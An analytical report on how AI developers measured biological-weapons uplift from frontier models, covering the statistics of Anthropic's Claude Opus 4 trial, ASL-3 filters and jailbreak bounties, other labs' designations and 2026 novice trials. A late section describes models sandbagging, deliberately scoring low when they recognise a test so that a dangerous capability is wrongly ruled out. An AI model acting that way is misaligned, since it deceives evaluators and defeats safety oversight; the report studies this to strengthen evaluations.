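The uplift measured in this trial could not have reached the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even a group with full marks would have shown an uplift of only 4×. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, it could have been at most 0.75. The trial could therefore clear a model, but it could hardly have shown that a model had crossed the threshold.

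### The margin of error

Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53× was only just below the acceptable limit, and the groups were small. Anthropic does not define "±" for this trial, so it is unclear how uncertain that result is.

Suppose first that it is a standard deviation, which describes how widely individual participants' scores were spread. With about nine people in each group, the standard error of each average is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 percentage points. That is 17% of the control group's score and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. The combined relative error is

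√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186.

The 95% interval is calculated on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.186), or about 1.44, gives an interval of roughly 1.75× to 3.6×. This includes the 2.8× limit, but its upper end is well below 5×.

If ± marks the lower and upper bounds of each average, the ratio could be as low as 50 ÷ 38, or about 1.3×, and as high as 76 ÷ 12, or about 6.3×. This range includes both limits, but it is probably too wide, since it assumes that the two averages are off by the full amount in opposite directions. If the bounds are 95% confidence intervals, combining them in the same way as before gives roughly 1.4× to 4.4×.

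The system card contains weak evidence that ± marks bounds. In a separate test of how often the models respond harmlessly to dangerous requests, Anthropic reports 98.43% ± 0.30% for Opus 4. Each response is either harmless or not, so the standard deviation would be about 12 percentage points, and ± must instead describe uncertainty about the average. But the two tests are in different parts of a long document, and different staff may have followed different conventions.

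The treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 hints at the opposite. If ± is a standard deviation, Sonnet 4's interval is about 1.2× to 2.5×, entirely below 2.8×, and Anthropic did conclude that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. If ± marks a 95% confidence interval, Sonnet 4's interval reaches about 3.0×, and this trial alone could not have shown that the model was below the threshold. But Anthropic may not have calculated an interval for either ratio. It wrote that Opus 4's result was "sufficiently close" to prevent a rule-out, which sounds like a judgement about the 2.53× ratio itself. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trial's statistical method as descriptive in a table of uplift studies.

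All of these calculations show that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, since even the lowest estimate is above 1×. Two earlier trials in the same table, one of GPT-4 with 100 participants and one of Claude 3 with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. The Opus 4 trial does not settle how large the effect is, which is what both of Anthropic's limits concern.

### Why a result under the limit led to ASL-3

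Opus 4 had only 0.27 to spare, less than the margin of error on any of the calculations above, so the trial could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. When Anthropic announced the decision, it said its policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. It added that the policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution. That word makes the step sound more optional than it was, because the policy, as Anthropic summarized it, required ASL-3 for a model that the company could not place well below the threshold.

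Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also discloses that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them. A somewhat lower score in the trial might therefore have led to the same outcome.

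Planning the safeguards months ahead gives staff less reason to hope for a reassuring test result, since they know the safeguards are coming anyway. But it also makes the designation less informative, because an outsider who knew only that Opus 4 was under ASL-3 could not tell how much of the decision came from the tests and how much from the earlier plan.

*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." But Kaplan said it was close enough that the company could not rule the risk out. He also suggested that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling indicated this "might be possible". Anthropic has not published that modelling, and the published trial gives little support for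 a claim that strong, as every plan in it had critical failures.

Nobody outside the company had to approve the decision. One internal team wrote the report on the model's capabilities and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then made the final decision. Perrigo points out that the policy was voluntary and that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying.

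### Where the other tests pointed

Anthropic ran several other tests of whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and they did not all agree.

| Test | Level set in advance | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | None; experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors remained |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% |
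| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A fully workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not achieved |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Reached on three |

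The red-teaming and the virology tasks raised the most concern. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. They found a marked increase in risk with Opus 4 and a smaller improvement with Sonnet 4, which they did not think was enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

In the virology tasks, the model worked alone, using software tools, on the stages of acquiring a dangerous virus, from planning the work to writing laboratory protocols. Opus 4's score of 83% on the first task exceeded the level Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. Anthropic said the two results increased its concern but did not declare the threshold crossed. Some caution about the score is reasonable because the model had five attempts at each task. In another biology test, Anthropic preferred the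 average over repeated attempts to the best one because an attacker could not tell which answer was right, and the same objection applies here.

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on these tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic still released it under ASL-2, based on its overall results. Anthropic therefore distinguished the two models by judging all the evidence rather than relying on a single test.

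SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical questions about laboratory virology, with images. In the version Anthropic used, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Opus 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 slightly worse, but all three beat the expert average. Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, so a score above the expert average could not by itself justify ASL-3. Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that models had passed the level set for it.

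The other test results weighed against ASL-3. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers. In the screening test, models produced DNA designs that would either assemble correctly or get past the screening, but never both. On the laboratory skills questions, which came from the public benchmark LAB-Bench, Opus 4 fell well short of the human level at interpreting figures.

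The seven tests are also not fully independent, because Deloitte graded the plan-writing trial, carried out the red-teaming, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists overrated the importance of some step in making a weapon, that mistake could have affected several results.

Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, the next level up, which at the time concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. Its evidence included two days of questioning by one expert, who thought Opus 4 unlikely to give specialists a worrying amount of help. The models scored clearly below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology exercises. This is fairly weak evidence for a confident conclusion, although Opus 4 also did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on most of the ASL-4 tests, so there was little sign of a large increase in capability.

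### The other uplift figure

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an uplift of 1.82× for Claude Opus 4, which comes from a different trial than the 2.53×. The paper describes 1.82× as a ratio of raw protocol scores in Anthropic's expert uplift trials, where the limit set in advance was 2×. The 2.53× comes from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, using either basic internet resources or Claude, and the limits were 2.8× and 5×.

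The 1.82× figure most likely comes from the "ASL-4 virology protocol uplift trial" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. If so, it bears on whether a model needs safeguards stricter than ASL-3. Anterola and colleagues place the figure in a table beside the statement that Anthropic could not rule out CB-1, which could easily confuse readers. They also warn that the figures from these trials come from small samples and have no confidence intervals.

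### What ASL-3 changed

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added separate filters and protection against more capable thieves.

Anthropic built the filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, from language models. Staff listed which uses were prohibited, which were clearly fine, and which could be legitimate but were close to dangerous ones. They used this list, the "constitution", to generate artificial conversations in each group, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers can block an answer while Claude is producing it.

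The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's defences on question after question. Anthropic's advisers thought the greatest danger came from a model that helped someone through a long project, so the filters are not meant to block every individual fact, such as the formula of a known nerve agent.

The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Kaplan told Perrigo that even among biological weapons, the company was concentrating on those that might cause a pandemic, and was not trying to block help with every one that could kill people. This narrow focus limited the burden on ordinary users but left some of the dangers that the threshold covered unfiltered.

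Anthropic supplemented the filters with slower checks. It used more powerful systems to search past conversations for jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch for them on public forums and black markets. It also paid researchers to report new ones, and aimed to strengthen its defences within days or weeks of finding one. By the time of release, the bounty programme had turned up one universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed it and, according to Perrigo, paid the finder $25,000.

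In an early form of managed access, customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from some of the filters. Anthropic checked that the organisation was genuine, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules in the past. It continued to monitor exempt users and could switch the filters back on.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

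The limited direct evidence on the filters is encouraging. Anthropic found that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of dangerous requests without them and 98.76% with them. The effect was larger in biology, where the filters blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated the relevant prompts. But these requests were simple, and a persistent expert might have more success getting harmful responses. The filters also require extra computing power and sometimes block innocent questions.

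Anthropic called the measure provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. It never announced such a finding. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still considered it hard in April 2026 to be confident whether a model passed CB-1, and it kept later models under the same designation. A precautionary designation can easily become permanent, because each new model is usually more capable than the earlier one that the developer could not show was below the threshold.

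### OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI made its first High designation in biology two months after Anthropic's decision. The system, ChatGPT agent, could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It also treated GPT-5 as High, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold (quoted by Anterola and colleagues).

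The High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they would not have had with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI has not yet published a concrete test for its definition of Critical in biology.

The most direct evidence for High would be a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who use the tools of 2021. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), published the month ChatGPT agent came out, listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and none for OpenAI. For GPT-5, Anterola and colleagues list expert red-teaming in place of an uplift trial. GPT-5 had also reached the top scores on OpenAI's written questions about all five stages of a biological attack, so OpenAI could not use those questions to rule out High.

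*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an earlier OpenAI trial that randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4 for tasks from each stage of an attack. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the uplift among the 100 participants, half of them experts and half students, was not significant. That result could not settle the status of GPT-5, a much more capable model.

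Anthropic and OpenAI thus reached similar decisions from different kinds of evidence. Anthropic had measured an effect on people, although the estimate was very uncertain. OpenAI relied mainly on expert opinion and tests of the model's knowledge, which are less direct evidence of the capability in its definition. Its precaution is still understandable. Once written tests are too easy for a model, a developer can either run a slow and expensive human trial before release or assume that the model might pass one. The second option is cheaper if the safeguards are ready and do not inconvenience many customers.

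### Google's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's framework covers a model in this position with an alert threshold, which lets the company report that the model has come close to the Critical Capability Level without reporting that it has reached that level.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models refuse biological questions, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the Critical Capability Level. Google still applied precautionary safeguards to it and to its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also below the critical level.

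By then Google had revised the definition of that level. Anterola and colleagues quote the September 2025 version, which a model meets if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in chosen scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Expected harm" combines the size of a harm with its probability. To apply the definition strictly, Google would need to estimate how often people would attempt an attack and succeed, and to measure how much the model helped.

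Companies can therefore give different labels to a model whose danger nobody has demonstrated or ruled out. Anthropic and OpenAI put such a model in the higher tier as a precaution. Google can place it between two thresholds and still strengthen its safeguards. Google's approach makes it clearer that nobody has established the higher capability, but a reader who looks only for crossed thresholds could wrongly conclude that Google had no concerns. The label also does not show how strong the safeguards are.

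### How the baseline can change the tier

Uplift depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. Had Anthropic's control group scored 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been about 2.9×, above the acceptable limit. In a group of nine, one participant scoring 27 percentage points lower would have lowered the average that much.

Giving the control group different tools could easily make a difference of that size. Anthropic says it measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, but the control group in its 2025 trial had only basic internet resources. These baselines differ if "tools" includes the chatbots of 2023. GPT-4 was already on sale that year, and a control group with access to it might have scored higher, which would have reduced Opus 4's measured uplift.

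OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this uncertainty because ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022. But a new model could qualify as High for giving help that people can already get from older chatbots. The baseline is also hard to reproduce in a trial, because the internet of 2025 contains new publications, AI-written text and search engines that answer questions directly. A control group using the 2025 internet would probably do better than people could have done in 2021, so the trial would understate the uplift as OpenAI defines it.

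Comparing a model with another recent model has the opposite effect. Opus 4's score was only 1.5 times that of Sonnet 4. Its uplift over Sonnet 3.7 was about 1.65×, a rough figure because it combines results from two rounds of testing. If Anthropic had used either model as the baseline, it would have measured Opus 4's uplift at well under 2.8×, even though the model's capabilities would have been the same.

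| What Opus 4's 63% is compared with | Comparison score | Uplift | Relation to the 2.8× limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker control group (hypothetical) | 22% | about 2.9× | Above |
| The actual internet-only group | 25% | 2.53× | Just below |
| People using Sonnet 3.7 (estimated from its 1.53×) | about 38% | about 1.65× | Well below |
| People using Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.5× | Well below |

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial built around such a comparison. Twenty people planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, to test whether an early version of the developer's model, Beam, helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model already available. The result was not statistically significant and included a large outlier, yet the developer concluded that neither model offered material uplift. Comparing two models cannot establish that, because both might help a great deal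 and by about the same amount.

Such comparisons also have a moving baseline, so many small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

A strong control group can also make a worrying result look reassuring. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people performed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model. The procedures were simple and the group was tiny, so the pilot showed little about Claude. But it suggested that a lack of practical skill may hold novices back less than many experts assume. Anthropic therefore helped fund a larger laboratory study, in which the performance of the people without AI would matter as much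 as the difference the model made.

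## What the 2026 trials with novices found

Most of the tests behind the 2025 designations assessed written work by people or models. Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices for longer, one in a working laboratory and the other with written and computer tasks. AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the laboratory work. In the other study, novices with AI scored several times as high as those without it and beat experts on some tests.

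### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders, who could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

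The novices worked on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure a quantity of RNA. Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and staff could teach them only about safety. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

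The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models had no safety classifiers switched on, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025), but this result is suggestive at best because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

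Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones, so a lead at the start carries over to later steps. In their statistical model of people's progress, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Further progress could matter outside the trial, since an attacker could keep working after eight weeks.

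### What four successes against five can rule out

The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

A standard formula shows how large a trial would need to be to detect a doubling. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

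n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is and z₂ on how often the trial should detect a real effect. Take p₁ as 6.6% and p₂ as 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detection and a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and n comes to about 320. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and needs about 250. It had fewer than a third of that number in each group.

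Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean AI nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, and planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions overestimated how well novices would do in general, and both implied that AI would more than double the success rate.

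Because there were only nine successes to compare, the team also ran an analysis that combined all five tasks and accounted for differences in difficulty and personal skill. The team estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison, but it is still the best available estimate of the effect's size.

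For the three central tasks together, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw count slightly favoured the internet group. The estimate differs in direction from the raw count because nine successes carry little information and the model also draws on results from the other tasks. Cubing 1.42 is not a reliable way to estimate the ratio for the three-task sequence, since it gives about 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate.

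### Similar novices, with written questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of problems solvable at a desk. Most of the team came from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, using AI for some and not for others. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

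AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18% accuracy. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

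The Virology Capabilities Test is the most useful comparison because experts and models have taken it too. The scores for unaided models come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Who answered | Average score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | Up to 90 minutes a question |
| Expert virologists | 22.2% | 15 to 30 minutes a question, no AI or help from colleagues |
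| Novices with the internet and AI | 27.7% | Up to 90 minutes a question |
| Leading models in 2026, alone | 55–61% | No human involved |

The novices had at least three times as long as the experts, so comparing the two groups overstates how well the novices did. The comparison between the two novice conditions is fairer, but it is based on only ten people. Some of the study's participants also had experience in testing language models, so a hobbyist with a chatbot might not do as well.

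Assisted novices scored lower than unaided models partly because they used older models than the ones in the last row. But when Zhang and colleagues compared novices with models from the same period, the models usually still did better alone. On a test of molecular biology methods, for example, unaided models scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices must often have received a correct answer, or been able to get one, and submitted something else. About half of them expressed uncertainty when different models gave them different answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

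AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people with it scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Everyone had received the published paper describing the method. Much of AI's help on other tasks may have been in finding the right information, which the paper made unnecessary here. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

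Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion goes too far, because participants who didn't mention difficulty may never have asked for anything the safeguards were meant to block, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3.

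### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

The experts who write a test question have already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant facts and described them in technical language, so a novice can copy the question into a chatbot. In the laboratory, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem before asking about it, and may leave out the detail that explains it. Hong and colleagues think this is one reason why benchmarks overstate a model's value to novices.

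Novices are also bad at spotting wrong answers. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The problem was worst in DNA assembly, where models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. A wrong answer that would lose one mark on a test can delay laboratory work by a week. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

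Some of what participants needed to learn was easier to watch than to read. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though judging the health of cells partly depends on how they look. Better training might have helped participants get more out of the models, but those who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. This is hard to interpret, since participants who were struggling may have asked for more help.

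The results also differ because the studies count success differently. A written test gives credit for every correct answer, but the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only people who succeeded at all three tasks, so an improvement on one task doesn't show up if the person fails another. The baselines differ as well. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells, so the uplift on that task could have been at most 1.8×, even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. On the Virology Capabilities Test the internet group scored 5.1%, which leaves room for an uplift of almost 20×. The ratios of 1.25 in the laboratory and 5.4 on the written test therefore can't be compared directly. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) announces a review of the gap between biosecurity measurements and real danger.

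### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience, such as a feel for when cells look unhealthy. If making weapons requires a lot of it, a model that produces text can give a novice only limited help.

Olvera takes this view and cites the Active Site trial as evidence. She notes that fewer than 8% of either group completed the workflow, which used a virus simpler than influenza and did not involve trying to spread anything. She adds that the trial left out obstacles such as materials degrading during delays and equipment drifting out of adjustment. In an ordinary laboratory, a colleague notices a problem or a technician fixes it, but a person working in secret has neither.

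SecureBio published a reply to arguments of this kind on 28 October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four others, object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They arrange them by how long a novice would need to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as handling liquids and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
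| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the most basic skills are real barriers, but they claim the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which a great many people have. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living systems.

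Those numbers show that basic skills are common, but they are weaker evidence of how easily someone could acquire them alone, because students have teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no instructor, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Yet over nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the central tasks, even with materials and a fully equipped laboratory.

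Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus. The worry is reasonable, but five of the nine who completed the whole sequence had no AI, so their success is evidence about how much protection inexperience offers and very little evidence about what AI adds.

In SecureBio's argument too, the size of the danger and AI's contribution to it are separate questions. If novices can pick up basic skills from videos and practice, the danger is greater than Olvera suggests, but AI can add less to those skills. Its largest contribution would be at the lower end of the table, helping people diagnose failures that would otherwise take years of experience to understand. The Virology Capabilities Test measures something close to this, and models do very well on it. The trial suggests that novices could not make full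 use of that ability in mid-2025. We can't tell from it whether they could with a model that makes fewer mistakes and asks for missing details.

The main disagreement is about which skills the easiest dangerous project requires. Public evidence may never settle it, because describing such a project in enough detail to prove the point would also show readers how to carry it out.

### Results that arrive after the models have changed

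The laboratory trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants could also use GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Hindustan Times counted four new leading models with better biological abilities in the six months that Active Site took to publish.

Torres thinks the newer models are less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. If he is right, they have improved at the task where the AI group benefited least from its advantage. The trial's estimate of about 1.4× may therefore be too low for current models, though nobody can tell by how much from the 2025 data. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but Hindustan Times expected models to have improved again by the time its results came out.

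Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to catch up. Researchers would collect past trials, note how each model had scored on standard benchmarks, and fit an equation of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift that people showed, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from the earlier trials. A developer could then put a new model's scores into the equation and get a predicted uplift within hours. It would run a human trial only as an occasional check, or if the prediction passed a limit set in advance.

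The idea is sensible, but biology does not yet have the data for it. Earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance were rare and mostly small or short, with ten people or fewer in the pilots. Fitting an equation with several weights would take many more trials, all on comparable tasks. In the 2026 studies, models of roughly the same generation raised novices' scores more than fivefold on a virology test but had no detectable effect on completing the laboratory sequence. An equation fitted to written trials would have wrongly predicted a large benefit in the laboratory.

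Saturated benchmarks create another difficulty, because the predicted uplift would stay the same even if the help that people get kept improving.

### Deciding in advance what counts as uplift

People can also disagree about whether a trial's result crosses a threshold, because developers word their thresholds loosely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and outside specialists, proposes written criteria instead. In biology, for instance, participants must have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. The attack they plan must aim to cause at least 100 casualties and cover the main stages from acquiring materials to evading defences.

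The most important criterion defines material uplift using a study with three groups. One group plans an attack without the model and later revises the plan with its help, one never has the model, and one has it from the start. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which involved AI. A model gives material uplift if, on at least one measure, it improves plans both when people write from scratch and when they revise. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and must be at least 10% of the measure's range.

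The researchers tried the criteria on an unreleased model with 527 participants, about 140 of them in biology. They found no material uplift for biological weapons but did find it for radiological ones. They reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits after further safety training and filter changes. The biology result is in the same direction as the laboratory trial's, but nobody carried out the plans, so it doesn't measure manual skill.

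Written criteria make it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards, but they leave some choices open. Experts rated the instruction behind 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level, nearly double the 10% limit for that criterion. The same study could therefore support a claim that the model teaches at expert level or that it gives no material uplift. The framework is also unclear about how the criteria combine. Material uplift is decisive in one passage, while another requires a model to exceed all the capability criteria.

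Vaccaro and colleagues would object to how strict the test is. They argue that in safety work a missed danger is a worse mistake than a false alarm, whereas ordinary research guards mainly against false alarms. They warn that the kind of correction the Amazon study used can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results with and without it. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

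Someone then has to decide how large an effect the trial should be able to detect. At the laboratory trial's baseline of 6.6%, a one-sided test would need about 440 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect worth worrying about, and detecting that would take only about 45 people in each group. Active Site's trial was comfortably large enough to detect a fivefold uplift.

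The choice also changes what a null result can establish. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude every effect above a stated size. The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval was 2.62×, so the trial supports a claim that the effect was below fivefold for those participants and models, but not a claim that AI less than doubled the success rate. That upper end is also slightly below the 2.8× that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4.

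These results don't establish how much harm the uplift would cause. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Even a perfect laboratory trial would help estimate only the chance of success, and only for the steps it covered. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the public evidence on biology is too limited to support a numerical threshold.

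### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements assume that a model performs in a test as it would in use. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can "sandbag" by deliberately scoring below their ability, or refusing to answer, during an evaluation. Sandbagging requires some sign that the model is being tested. Benchmarks contain many such signs, since their questions have a fixed format and often concern the subjects that developers worry about.

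The error would be most serious when a developer uses a test to rule out a dangerous capability. A low score on a written test is normally good evidence that a model would make a poor tutor, but only if the model was trying. Suppose a developer treats any score below 50% as reassuring, as Anthropic did in its long virology tasks. A model that could answer 60% of the questions, but gave wrong answers to a quarter of those it knew, would score 45% and be judged safe.

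Refusals can lower a model's score without any deception. When Zhang and colleagues tested unaided models on their long virology task, they counted each refusal as zero. A model with strong safety training could then look less capable than a weaker model that answered everything, until a user got past its refusals. Developers reduce this problem by testing versions that rarely refuse, but that would not detect a model that answers every question and gets some wrong on purpose.

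Trials with people offer some protection against a model that holds back when it detects a test, because a novice's muddled questions over several weeks look more like ordinary use than a benchmark does. If a model still held back, the results of the participants who had access to it would be closer to those of the internet group, and the trial would underestimate uplift.

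## Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

Trials with novices are relevant to the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns experts, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether a new model had reached it. The company released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and blocks help in several risky fields. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer blocks, and is available only to approved users. In the system card of 9 June, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

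### What the two thresholds require

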